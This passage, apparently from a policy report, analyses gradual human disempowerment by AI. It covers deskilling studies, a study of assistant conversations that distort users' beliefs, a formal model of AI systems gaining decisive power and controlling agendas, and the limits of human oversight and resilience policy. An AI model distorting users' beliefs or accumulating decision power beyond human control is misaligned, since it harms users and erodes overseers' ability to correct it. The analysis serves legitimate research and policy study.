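A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. That final rate was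 not significantly different, statistically, from their starting rate.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after people stop using AI. They also caution that some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the Polish finding needed confirmation and that deskilling had no established remedy.

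### 1.5 million conversations with an assistant

These experiments cover narrow professional tasks. *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026, covers how people use an AI assistant in other parts of their lives. It analyses 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on the consumer website of Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

Sharma and colleagues use the term "situational disempowerment" for distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgments, and actions that conflict with a person's own values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, a user who asks for the exact wording of a message to a partner and promises to send it has handed over a personal decision, whether or not the message turns out to be a mistake. An AI model rated how serious this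 potential was in each conversation, and its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. There was evidence that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these last two figures as probable underestimates, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never tell the assistant.

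Small percentages can still amount to many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

The researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to please users might unintentionally encourage the pattern.

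Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper, so the team knew of the collective claim. The researchers explain that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, and that situational disempowerment was a form they could feasibly investigate. They add that gradual disempowerment could occur "with or without" much situational disempowerment, so their rates of situational disempowerment do not measure gradual disempowerment.

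### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) instead begins with the group. This report for RAND, a US research organisation, is not an official document, but it gives officials something collective to measure. It uses social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision (*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, 2026).

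The central idea is the decisive coalition, which in social choice theory is a group whose members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three councillors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The third shows most clearly what happens if the five councillors, one after another, let an AI system cast their votes.

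| Votes cast by AI | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A five-member council needs three votes to pass a measure, however many councillors delegate their votes to AI systems, but delegation changes who can supply those votes. After two councillors have delegated, the remaining three can still pass anything they agree on. After a third delegates, the remaining two can pass nothing without an AI vote, while the AI systems can pass anything without a human one. The third councillor made the same choice as the first, perhaps for equally good reasons, but it had a very different effect because two others had already delegated.

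Whether the council can recover depends on its rules. If councillors may take back their own votes at any time, the third councillor can undo the change immediately. If restoring a vote requires a majority of the council, the two remaining humans need an AI system to vote with them.

This is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. They identify two other ways for people to lose that power. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part, as when one official with software replaces a council of five. Under agenda control, AI shapes the choices that people see. If an AI system reduces 40 proposals for a site to a shortlist of three, the five councillors still cast all the votes, but no majority can choose any of the other 37. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as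 the subtlest of the three because people would not know what the system had left out.

The model's main result is that the process has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The council could reach it with only three AI votes. If all three came from the same AI model and always agreed, they would act as one voter who always won. A human dictator would also satisfy this condition, so an auditor would have to check who was in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remained.

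The model does not estimate how likely this end state is, or show that any real institution is near it. Officials can use it to track the first two elements of gradual disempowerment, the collective loss and the replacement of people, and it also addresses irreversibility. But its metrics cover only who can make a decision, not the influence that taxpayers and nurses have because a government needs them. If the government stopped needing them, they would lose that influence, but every decisive coalition in the cabinet could still be entirely human.

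### When everyone delegates sensibly

That kind of loss can happen even if nobody trusts AI too much. Suppose 1,000 people handle a city's payroll and permits. They make 5 errors in every 100 cases, an AI system makes 1, and they know this. The city offers each of them €2,000 a year to hand their cases to the system and supervise it.

Until now the staff could win better pay by threatening to strike. Each person who accepts the offer makes a strike slightly less disruptive, which costs every member of staff €5 a year in bargaining power. The choice is easy for any one person, because they gain €2,000 and lose €5. But once all 1,000 have accepted, each has gained €2,000 and lost €5,000.

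Everyone ends up €3,000 worse off, but the problem would not show up in a test for overreliance, because the staff trusted the system exactly as much as its record justified. The city's residents also get fewer mistakes, and training the staff to be more sceptical would only bring some of the errors back. An agreement to limit how many staff accepted the offer could have protected them, if they had made it while a strike would still have been disruptive.

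The numbers are invented and the staff might have seen the danger in time, but researchers had described this kind of loss before NIST wrote its profile. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the term "collective disempowerment" for a community giving up decisions, such as its tax policy, to an AI system. It stresses that this is not inevitable, because people would have to choose it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that if people trust AI agents with more of their affairs, a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Power could then move to the small groups that control the models, or away from humans altogether, even if each person had picked the best agent available.

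Better AI can reduce overreliance while increasing the collective loss. Suppose the benefits officer who missed 8 errors in 100 cases gets a new system that makes one error in 1,000. Approving everything might now be reasonable, because such rare mistakes wouldn't justify checking every case. The officer's trust is then no longer excessive by NIST's standard, but the ministry has much less reason to employ the officer.

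Individual overreliance can also lead people to take back control. If a bank's staff trust a poor system too much, customers lose money and complain, and the bank may put people back in charge. These errors do harm, but they also give people a reason to rely on the system less, and people don't get that warning when a system works well.

### Lost skills and the way back

Overreliance still matters to the 2025 claim because it affects whether people can recover what they have delegated. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons a loss of agency might be irreversible: AI systems that held the power would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complex.

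*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently. Lost skills may barely affect people's current influence. When the city's staff forget how to run a payroll, residents notice no difference as long as the system works. But the chance of avoiding a permanent loss falls every year, because the city becomes less able to manage without the system.

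The colonoscopy studies are only mildly reassuring about this. The Norwegian doctors' results did not decline after the AI was removed, but they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Neither study could show how well doctors would manage without AI if they had trained with it from the start.

A workforce can also lose a skill without any of its members getting worse at it. Suppose the city needs 500 trained people to run its payroll and permits by hand. If 8% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, 472 are left after nine years. Each of them may be as skilled as ever, so individual tests would find no deskilling, but the city could no longer do the work without AI until it trained new staff. The longer it waited, the fewer people would be left to teach them.

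This is also why a loss that is harmless for one person can be serious for a country. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered in their sense, and they are right about the individual, who still gets home. But if nobody in a country can navigate any other way, the country depends on whoever runs the satellites.

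Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. The city would need a larger exercise than the "reliance drills" for employees in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. It could switch the system off for a week to see whether its remaining staff can pay everyone on time.

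## Does human oversight of each system keep people in charge of institutions?

Few official texts require an institution to prove that it could manage without its AI. Far more require human oversight, meaning that assigned people can understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. This requirement goes back to 2019 and was meant to keep particular systems from making mistakes or treating people unfairly, not to address gradual disempowerment. The ability to stop every system may not keep people in charge of an institution, because the institution may need fewer and fewer people even if its overseers prevent every such mistake.

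### From the 2019 guidelines to Article 14

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements. An independent expert group wrote these voluntary guidelines for the European Commission and presented them in April 2019, almost six years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The guidelines describe three forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic and social effects, and decides whether to use it.

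The last form is broad enough to cover how widespread use of AI in a ministry would affect citizens' influence. But the experts dealt with AI's effects on society mainly under a separate requirement, "societal and environmental well-being". Legislators then narrowed the idea of oversight when they wrote it into the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current wording, including the July 2026 amendments. The article applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers. Others have sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as education, asylum, criminal justice and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

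The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
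- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" from a high-risk system. The article therefore addresses harm from one system, usually through a fault, a bias or misuse. At least two people must confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article sets no minimum number of overseers for other high-risk systems and no limit, for any system, on how many decisions one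 person may oversee.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the EU AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. They point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. A breach would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a related difficulty, the lack of clear standards for when oversight counts as "effective".

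An earlier European Parliament opinion went further, warning that people working with AI can miss opportunities to gain experience and improve their skills, which affects whether they could take the work back. Laux and Ruschemeier did not find this warning in the Act's final recitals.

### Fewer approvals as AI agents improve

Article 14 works best for a system whose output an official can read before acting on it, but AI agents may take hundreds of steps without pausing. A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 10, on human oversight, starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action.

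Under the principle, people should instead make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. An agent that handles a company's invoices might pay small bills by itself but stop for approval before sending €50,000 to a new supplier. Developers should build in ways for the agent to pause and ask. Deployers should choose a suitable mix of approvals, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

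Principle 10 also recommends "graduated autonomy", under which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This makes sense for preventing accidents, but it also means people make fewer decisions as agents improve. The principle sets no general minimum for how much people should continue to decide.

The companion report states the limits of oversight plainly. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell AI agents, have warned of "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they start approving them without looking. Anthropic's data on agent use is a little more encouraging. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

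Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the ten principles deal with agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Following all of them "does not preclude risks that propagate through societal systems" and reach people who have nothing to do with the agent. They recommend overseeing each agent but do not claim that this would protect society as a whole, and they call for more research on these wider risks.

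### Whether overseers correct algorithms

Human oversight has trouble preventing even the mistakes and unfairness it is meant to catch. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can get around by having somebody rubber-stamp the result. Fourteen relied on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

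Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. London police thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

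Oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose which of these people to "hire" or "lend to". Each professional saw 12 pairs of candidates and earned more for choosing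 well.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who worked without either system tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The professionals picked up some of the generic system's bias even though they chose the candidate a system graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

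Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. Though this was a small group of volunteers, the finding matters for gradual disempowerment because overseers who would correct a machine but not their employer give people little protection if the employer's aims change.

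The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes similar problems at two public agencies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia, the "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to review the demands, but their targets rewarded volume, and many went out without a proper check.

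All this evidence concerns oversight as organisations have practised it, and other designs may work better. Green mentions one promising technique, in which officials make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Some researchers also think human judgement is essential. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that borrowers' circumstances are often too complex for an algorithm alone. But *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) cautions that researchers still know little about how such arrangements work in practice.

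### A benefits agency with perfect oversight

Even if all these problems were solved, people could control every AI system in an institution and still not control the institution, as the example of a benefits agency illustrates.

The agency decides a million claims a year. It has 2,000 caseworkers who each work 1,600 hours a year, so each claim gets a little over three hours of human attention. The agency then buys an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, and keeps 100 of them as overseers. Each claim now gets just under ten minutes of human attention. The overseers are well trained, know about automation bias and can reverse any decision or stop the system. In this example, a court would accept the arrangement as full compliance with Article 14.

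The agency has lost 95% of its caseworkers. It is also losing expertise, though more slowly, because the first overseers have decided thousands of claims themselves, while their successors will only have checked a machine's decisions.

Citizens have less bargaining power too. Suppose the government now gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. Ministers decide to cut the benefit by a third, and parliament agrees. The provider updates the system, which applies the new rate without error. An overseer reviews a claim and rightly approves it, because the amount is correct.

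An overseer checks whether a decision follows the rules. Under gradual disempowerment, the rules themselves may get worse for people because the government has less reason to care about their welfare. A benefit cut that left people destitute might breach their fundamental rights, but the fault would be in the law, and an overseer could not fix it by rejecting the system's decisions one at a time.

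The 2,000 caseworkers would have had to apply the new rate too. But they could have gone on strike, which ministers would have had to take seriously because claimants would have gone unpaid. They also knew from their work what a cut would do to claimants, and there were enough of them to make that knowledge hard to ignore.

### How much oversight could preserve

Mandatory oversight could still slow this process, even though legislators wrote it for another purpose. It keeps some people employed who understand the work and can refuse to do it. The government cannot dismiss the last 100 overseers while the law requires somebody to do their job. If they all went on strike, the agency could not lawfully run the system until it found qualified replacements, so each of them might have more leverage than a caseworker had before.

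Delay alone is valuable. If replacing the caseworkers takes twenty years instead of five, citizens have several more elections in which to object, and the government will still need their taxes during some of those elections.

How much human control the rule preserves depends on how much work it leaves to people. The agency would need about 313 overseers if every claim had to get 30 minutes of human attention, and about 21 if every claim had to get two. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks" but sets no time per decision. Canada's rules for federal agencies are stricter in one respect, since Green reports that they require a human to make the final decision when its likely impact is high, though a person can do that in two minutes.

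Staff also retain less knowledge when they check decisions than when they make them. Although Article 14 does not require it, the agency could have staff decide one claim in twenty without the system. This would take about 100 more caseworkers, but it would maintain their skills and independently test the system's accuracy.

The power to refuse is the weakest part of the defence. It belongs to the overseers, not to the citizens whose claims they check. A hundred people with secure jobs may have little in common with claimants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. Polish advisers had a formal right to overrule the algorithm, but that right did not help much when their managers objected.

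### Whether the rule would last

Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who insists on using people where AI is cheaper to lose out to competitors. A law can prevent this within a single market. If every bank must have a person spend 30 minutes reviewing each loan, no bank loses customers to a domestic rival because of the cost of review. Foreign banks may still have an advantage, and domestic banks can still compete by doing as little oversight as they can get away with, especially while there is no clear test of whether oversight is effective.

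Benefits agencies do not compete for claimants, but they have to work within a budget, and this can also put pressure on human review. In Robodebt, pressure to process more cases undermined that review. This is only one case, though, and there is little direct evidence on whether competition erodes oversight rules.

Better AI may be a greater threat to the rule than competition, because it weakens the official reason for having overseers. Suppose the agency's system makes 10,000 mistakes in its million decisions. The overseers reverse 9,000 decisions, 3,000 correctly and 6,000 wrongly, so the agency ends up with 13,000 mistakes. A government that wanted oversight only to reduce errors would have a good reason to abolish it. That reason would probably get stronger as the system improved, and by then the system would also be able to replace more people.

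A rule meant to preserve people's influence would need a different justification. Countries that use juries, for example, do so partly because they want ordinary citizens to take part in justice, so a study finding that judges made slightly fewer mistakes would not settle whether to keep juries. Legislators could defend human caseworkers in the same way, but Article 14 contains no such argument.

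Green proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm was suitable and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight would work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. In the example, citizens could then consider the reduction from 2,000 caseworkers to 100 before the agency made it.

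Green designed this process to stop governments from using faulty or unjust algorithms, so an accurate and lawful system might pass easily. Reviewers would also have to ask how many people could still do the work in ten years, and how hard it would be to return the work to people. Citizens would need this power while the government still depended on them, because ministers who no longer needed their cooperation could ignore or abolish the review.

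## Does "societal resilience" fit a slow loss?

"Societal resilience" seems to fit a slow loss of human influence better than oversight does, because it concerns how a whole society copes when safeguards on individual systems fail. Overseers can correct an AI system's mistakes, but they can do little for a society whose institutions need fewer and fewer people. However, official writers mostly apply the term to sudden events such as cyberattacks, and they tend to judge success by whether services keep running, which could happen even as people lost their influence.

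### Four responses to a shock

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call a society resilient if its systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and harms from AI. They want resilience partly because some risks come from how AI interacts with institutions, which no developer can control. That reason applies well to gradual disempowerment.

The definition mentions harms as well as shocks, but all four functions deal with shocks. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during a shock, and recovery restores normal function afterwards. Adaptation changes society so that the next shock does less damage. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the functions with a table of examples, condensed here.

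| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders | Contact tracing and quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor log-ins | Isolating infected systems while backups run | Restoring data from offline copies | Incident reporting and incentives for better security |
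| Synthetic media and manipulation | Media literacy and disclosure of AI-made content | Real-time detection | Corrections to the public | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |
| Several risks at once | Public education, audits and simulations of social effects | People who keep critical functions going when AI fails | Emergency plans for restoring service | Insurance and technical standards |

No row in the table covers a loss of human influence. The measure in the last row comes closest, since it keeps people involved in important work, but only as a precaution against AI failing. Bengio and colleagues took their examples from risks that predate AI, which may partly explain the gap. Governments have dealt with epidemics for centuries, but they have no experience with institutions that no longer need most people.

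The document does not restrict the term to sudden events, though. Outside the table, it applies the four functions to the labour market. A government could resist by monitoring which occupations are at risk, absorb job losses through unemployment insurance and training partnerships, recover through reskilling, and adapt through lifelong learning. Most of these measures help workers change jobs, so they depend on employers still wanting to hire people.

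### A fourth pillar for misuse and malfunction

The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience a fourth pillar in 2026 because a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The incidents they describe include largely automated cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and chatbots that supported vulnerable users' harmful beliefs.

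Much of the resilience section follows from this concern. The part on monitoring covers who uses large amounts of computing power, where AI-generated content and harmful models come from, and how AI companies use their models internally. The part on incidents covers shared incident reports, institutions' ability to recover from disruption, and preparation for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats.

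Casper and Mindermann propose measuring how far AI companies have automated their own research, for instance by recording how they divide research effort between people and AI. Similar records from a tax office or a newspaper would help monitor gradual disempowerment, because they would show how far AI was replacing people there. But Casper and Mindermann propose the measure only for AI companies, where they worry that automated research could speed up progress beyond what society can manage.

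Casper and Mindermann name the larger danger in the last part of the section, on institutions for AI agents. They want new institutions partly to avoid "gradual human disempowerment due to AI economic competition and cultural displacement", citing Kulveit and colleagues. This sentence mentions displacement, which their sentence on gradual loss of control does not, but it leaves out the state.

The proposed institutions mostly address the trustworthiness of AI agents rather than gradual disempowerment. They include market rules suited to AI participants, reputation and contract systems for agents, and bodies that advise on what AI behaviour is acceptable. More trustworthy agents would be worthwhile, but they would give companies less reason to keep people in the same jobs. A firm that can rely on an AI purchasing agent to honour its contracts may dismiss its human buyers sooner. The summary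 for policymakers refers readers to the parts on monitoring and incidents, but not to the part on these institutions.

### What the UK wanted its grants to protect

*Our Research Agenda*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes societal resilience in terms of the risks that will emerge as advanced AI spreads and interacts with "economic and societal structures". The institute pays particular attention to places where people may encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". That phrase could describe a citizen dealing with an automated ministry, but the large-scale risks the agenda lists are more conventional, and include overreliance, unstable markets, unreliable outputs and threats to infrastructure.

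The institute had already begun funding outside research on such risks under its earlier name. In the AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, it invited proposals to "safeguard societal systems" against risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models. More than 300 applications arrived. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the 20 winners would each receive up to £200,000 to help protect societal systems and critical infrastructure, such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. (The UK government later launched a separate Challenge Fund with the same limit per grant, partly to "harden critical industries".)

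The AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, defines systemic overreliance as many users or infrastructure companies acting on wrong AI outputs, or being unprepared for AI suddenly becoming unavailable. A country that depended entirely on accurate AI and had good backups would not meet this definition.

The same guidance includes a question about how to encourage AI that complements workers and makes them "more (and not less) valuable" instead of replacing them. This is close to the third element of the 2025 claim, since institutions have a practical reason to look after people whose work they value. However, the guidance treats this as a labour market question and does not connect it to people's influence over the state.

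The AI Security Institute limited the programme to developments that seemed plausible within two to five years. Its resilience team later chose four priorities: overreliance in critical services, emotional dependence, crime and financial instability. The team explains in *Navigating the uncharted* that it focuses on harms it can feasibly track and mitigate. This rule is sensible for a small team with a limited budget, but it will tend to exclude a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

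### Protecting a service without protecting people's influence

People usually talk about resilience when something disrupts normal life and they want it restored. Gradual disempowerment involves no such disruption. A ministry that replaces its staff with AI over ten years may never miss a payment, so there is no shock to absorb and no service to restore. What people consider normal also changes, because each new official learns the job as it exists after the previous round of automation.

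"Societal resilience" fits Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk much better than it fits gradual disempowerment. Stronger courts, banks and power grids would make the final collapse in her account less likely, but they would not by themselves give people more influence over a state that had stopped needing them.

Measures that protect a service can even speed up the loss. Suppose a city runs its payroll and permits on an AI system that fails one day in 100. The city could spend €25 million a year to keep 500 trained staff in reserve, or €1 million on a second AI system from another supplier. If the two systems fail independently, both will be down on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

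The second system is clearly the better purchase if the only test is whether the service keeps running. But only the staff could refuse an unjust order or take the work back permanently. Buying the second system also removes one of the city's few practical reasons to employ people who can do the work.

### Writing the missing row

The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues proposes enough remedies to attempt the row that the official table lacks.

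| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human influence | Measuring AI's influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and subsidising human participation | Redistributing revenue from taxes on AI | No remedy proposed | Faster and more representative democracy, laws people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests |

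Examples of "resist" are easy to find. Measurement is one, because Bengio and colleagues also count monitoring at-risk occupations as resistance. Kulveit and colleagues would add early warnings of harmful feedback between systems and track AI's part in activities that turn money into political power, such as lobbying.

However, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A company that sells DNA loses little by refusing a dangerous order, but an employer that must keep people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply loses money every year and has a growing reason to find a way around the rule. Countries that impose such limits may also fall behind countries that don't, so the researchers think success would depend on international coordination.

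The entry under "absorb" is much weaker. Redistribution would protect people's incomes, as unemployment insurance does in the official labour example, but it would not preserve their influence and could give the state more power over them.

The paper proposes no way for people to regain influence after losing it. This omission is to be expected, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may weaken society's usual ways of correcting its course and leave people in a position from which it is "impossible to recover".

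Official documents could still address recovery, because governments usually prepare for it in advance. They stockpile vaccines before an epidemic and back up data before a cyberattack. For gradual disempowerment, the equivalent would be trained staff and a legal right to take decisions back from AI. RAND advises assessing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which would help to check that both safeguards still worked.

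A hospital restores its data after an attack because it wants the data back, but a government funded by AI profits may not want to rehire its caseworkers. A law could partly address this by making each transfer of decisions to AI expire after five years unless parliament renewed it. The work would then return to people by default, if enough of them could still do it and the government had not repealed the law.

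"Adapt" fits the paper's more ambitious proposals, which would change institutions so that people kept their influence even if nobody needed their work. Most of these are still research goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling vision of how highly capable AI could run much of society while people kept meaningful influence. They doubt, for instance, that direct democracy would be enough, because it could expose the state more to harmful changes in culture. They call the missing field "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to keep whole systems of people and AI serving human values.

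People also usually adapt by learning from one shock before the next. Casper and Mindermann note that resilience benefits from repeated attempts but allows few of them. A permanent loss of influence would allow none, so people would have to adapt before it was complete.

### How climate policy handles slow change

A defender of the term can point out that climate policy already uses "resilience" for slow changes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, defines resilience as the capacity to cope with a hazardous event, trend or disturbance. Sea-level rise is a trend with no starting date, and planners try to keep places liveable as the water rises, without expecting to restore the old coastline. Under London's plan for the Thames estuary, for example, officials track sea level and can bring forward work on flood defences if the water rises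 faster than expected.

This is a good answer to the objection that resilience requires a shock and a return to normal. Officials could plan for lost influence in the same way. A city that needs 500 people trained to work without AI could start hiring whenever the number fell to 600. Choosing such thresholds for a whole society would be harder, and Kulveit and colleagues list it among the open research questions.

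Gradual disempowerment differs from sea-level rise because it weakens a government's reasons to protect people as the danger grows. The government needs its citizens less, while companies that profit from replacing them gain more money to spend on politics, including lobbying against protections. A plan to protect people's influence would therefore need to put more of its measures in place early, whereas plans for the Thames can leave some decisions to later governments.

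The term also has the advantage of making society the thing to be protected. EU law lists society among several things that a systemic risk might harm, but it puts the duties on the developers of particular models. Resilience doesn't require proof that one model caused the harm, so if ten companies together replaced a civil service, none could avoid responsibility by blaming the other nine.

Resilience also covers some connections between systems. Bengio and colleagues cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. An official used to looking for such connections might also ask what happens to elections when most voters depend on the state for their income.

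The drawback of societal resilience is that nobody in particular has to act. Bengio and colleagues note that its benefits are spread so widely that individual organisations tend to invest too little in it. The UK's 20 grants came to at most £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

Official writers could make the term fit much better by adding slow trends to the shocks and harms in its definition, as climate scientists have done, and by counting people's ability to overrule and replace their institutions among the critical functions that a society must maintain. The city could not then meet the standard just by buying a second AI system.

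## Does "human agency" mean a person's autonomy or a people's power?

When official writers define agency or autonomy, they nearly always mean one person's ability to make choices and act on them. They rarely use "human agency" to mean people's ability to overrule and replace their institutions, although the term seems to fit. They discuss the power of whole populations under other headings, such as democracy or concentration of power, where the usual worry is that a few people will gain too much power over everyone else. That worry overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but the two have different causes and partly different remedies.

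### Whose autonomy the definitions protect

The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides autonomy into three properties of an individual: authenticity, agency and competence. Roughly, a person is autonomous if their beliefs and values are their own, they can act on them, and they have the skills to do so.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty binds the states that ratify it and covers individual autonomy and democracy in separate articles. Article 7 requires states to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy". Article 5 requires them to seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine" democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to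 form opinions freely.

Article 5 makes the treaty broader than most official definitions because it concerns power that citizens hold together. But its wording best fits interference, such as a faked recording of a candidate or a government using AI to pressure judges. In a state funded by AI profits, elections can be fair and voters well informed, because nobody needs to interfere. A lawyer could argue that a government's independence from its taxpayers weakens the "effectiveness" of democratic institutions, which Article 5 also protects, but neither article mentions a government's need for its people.

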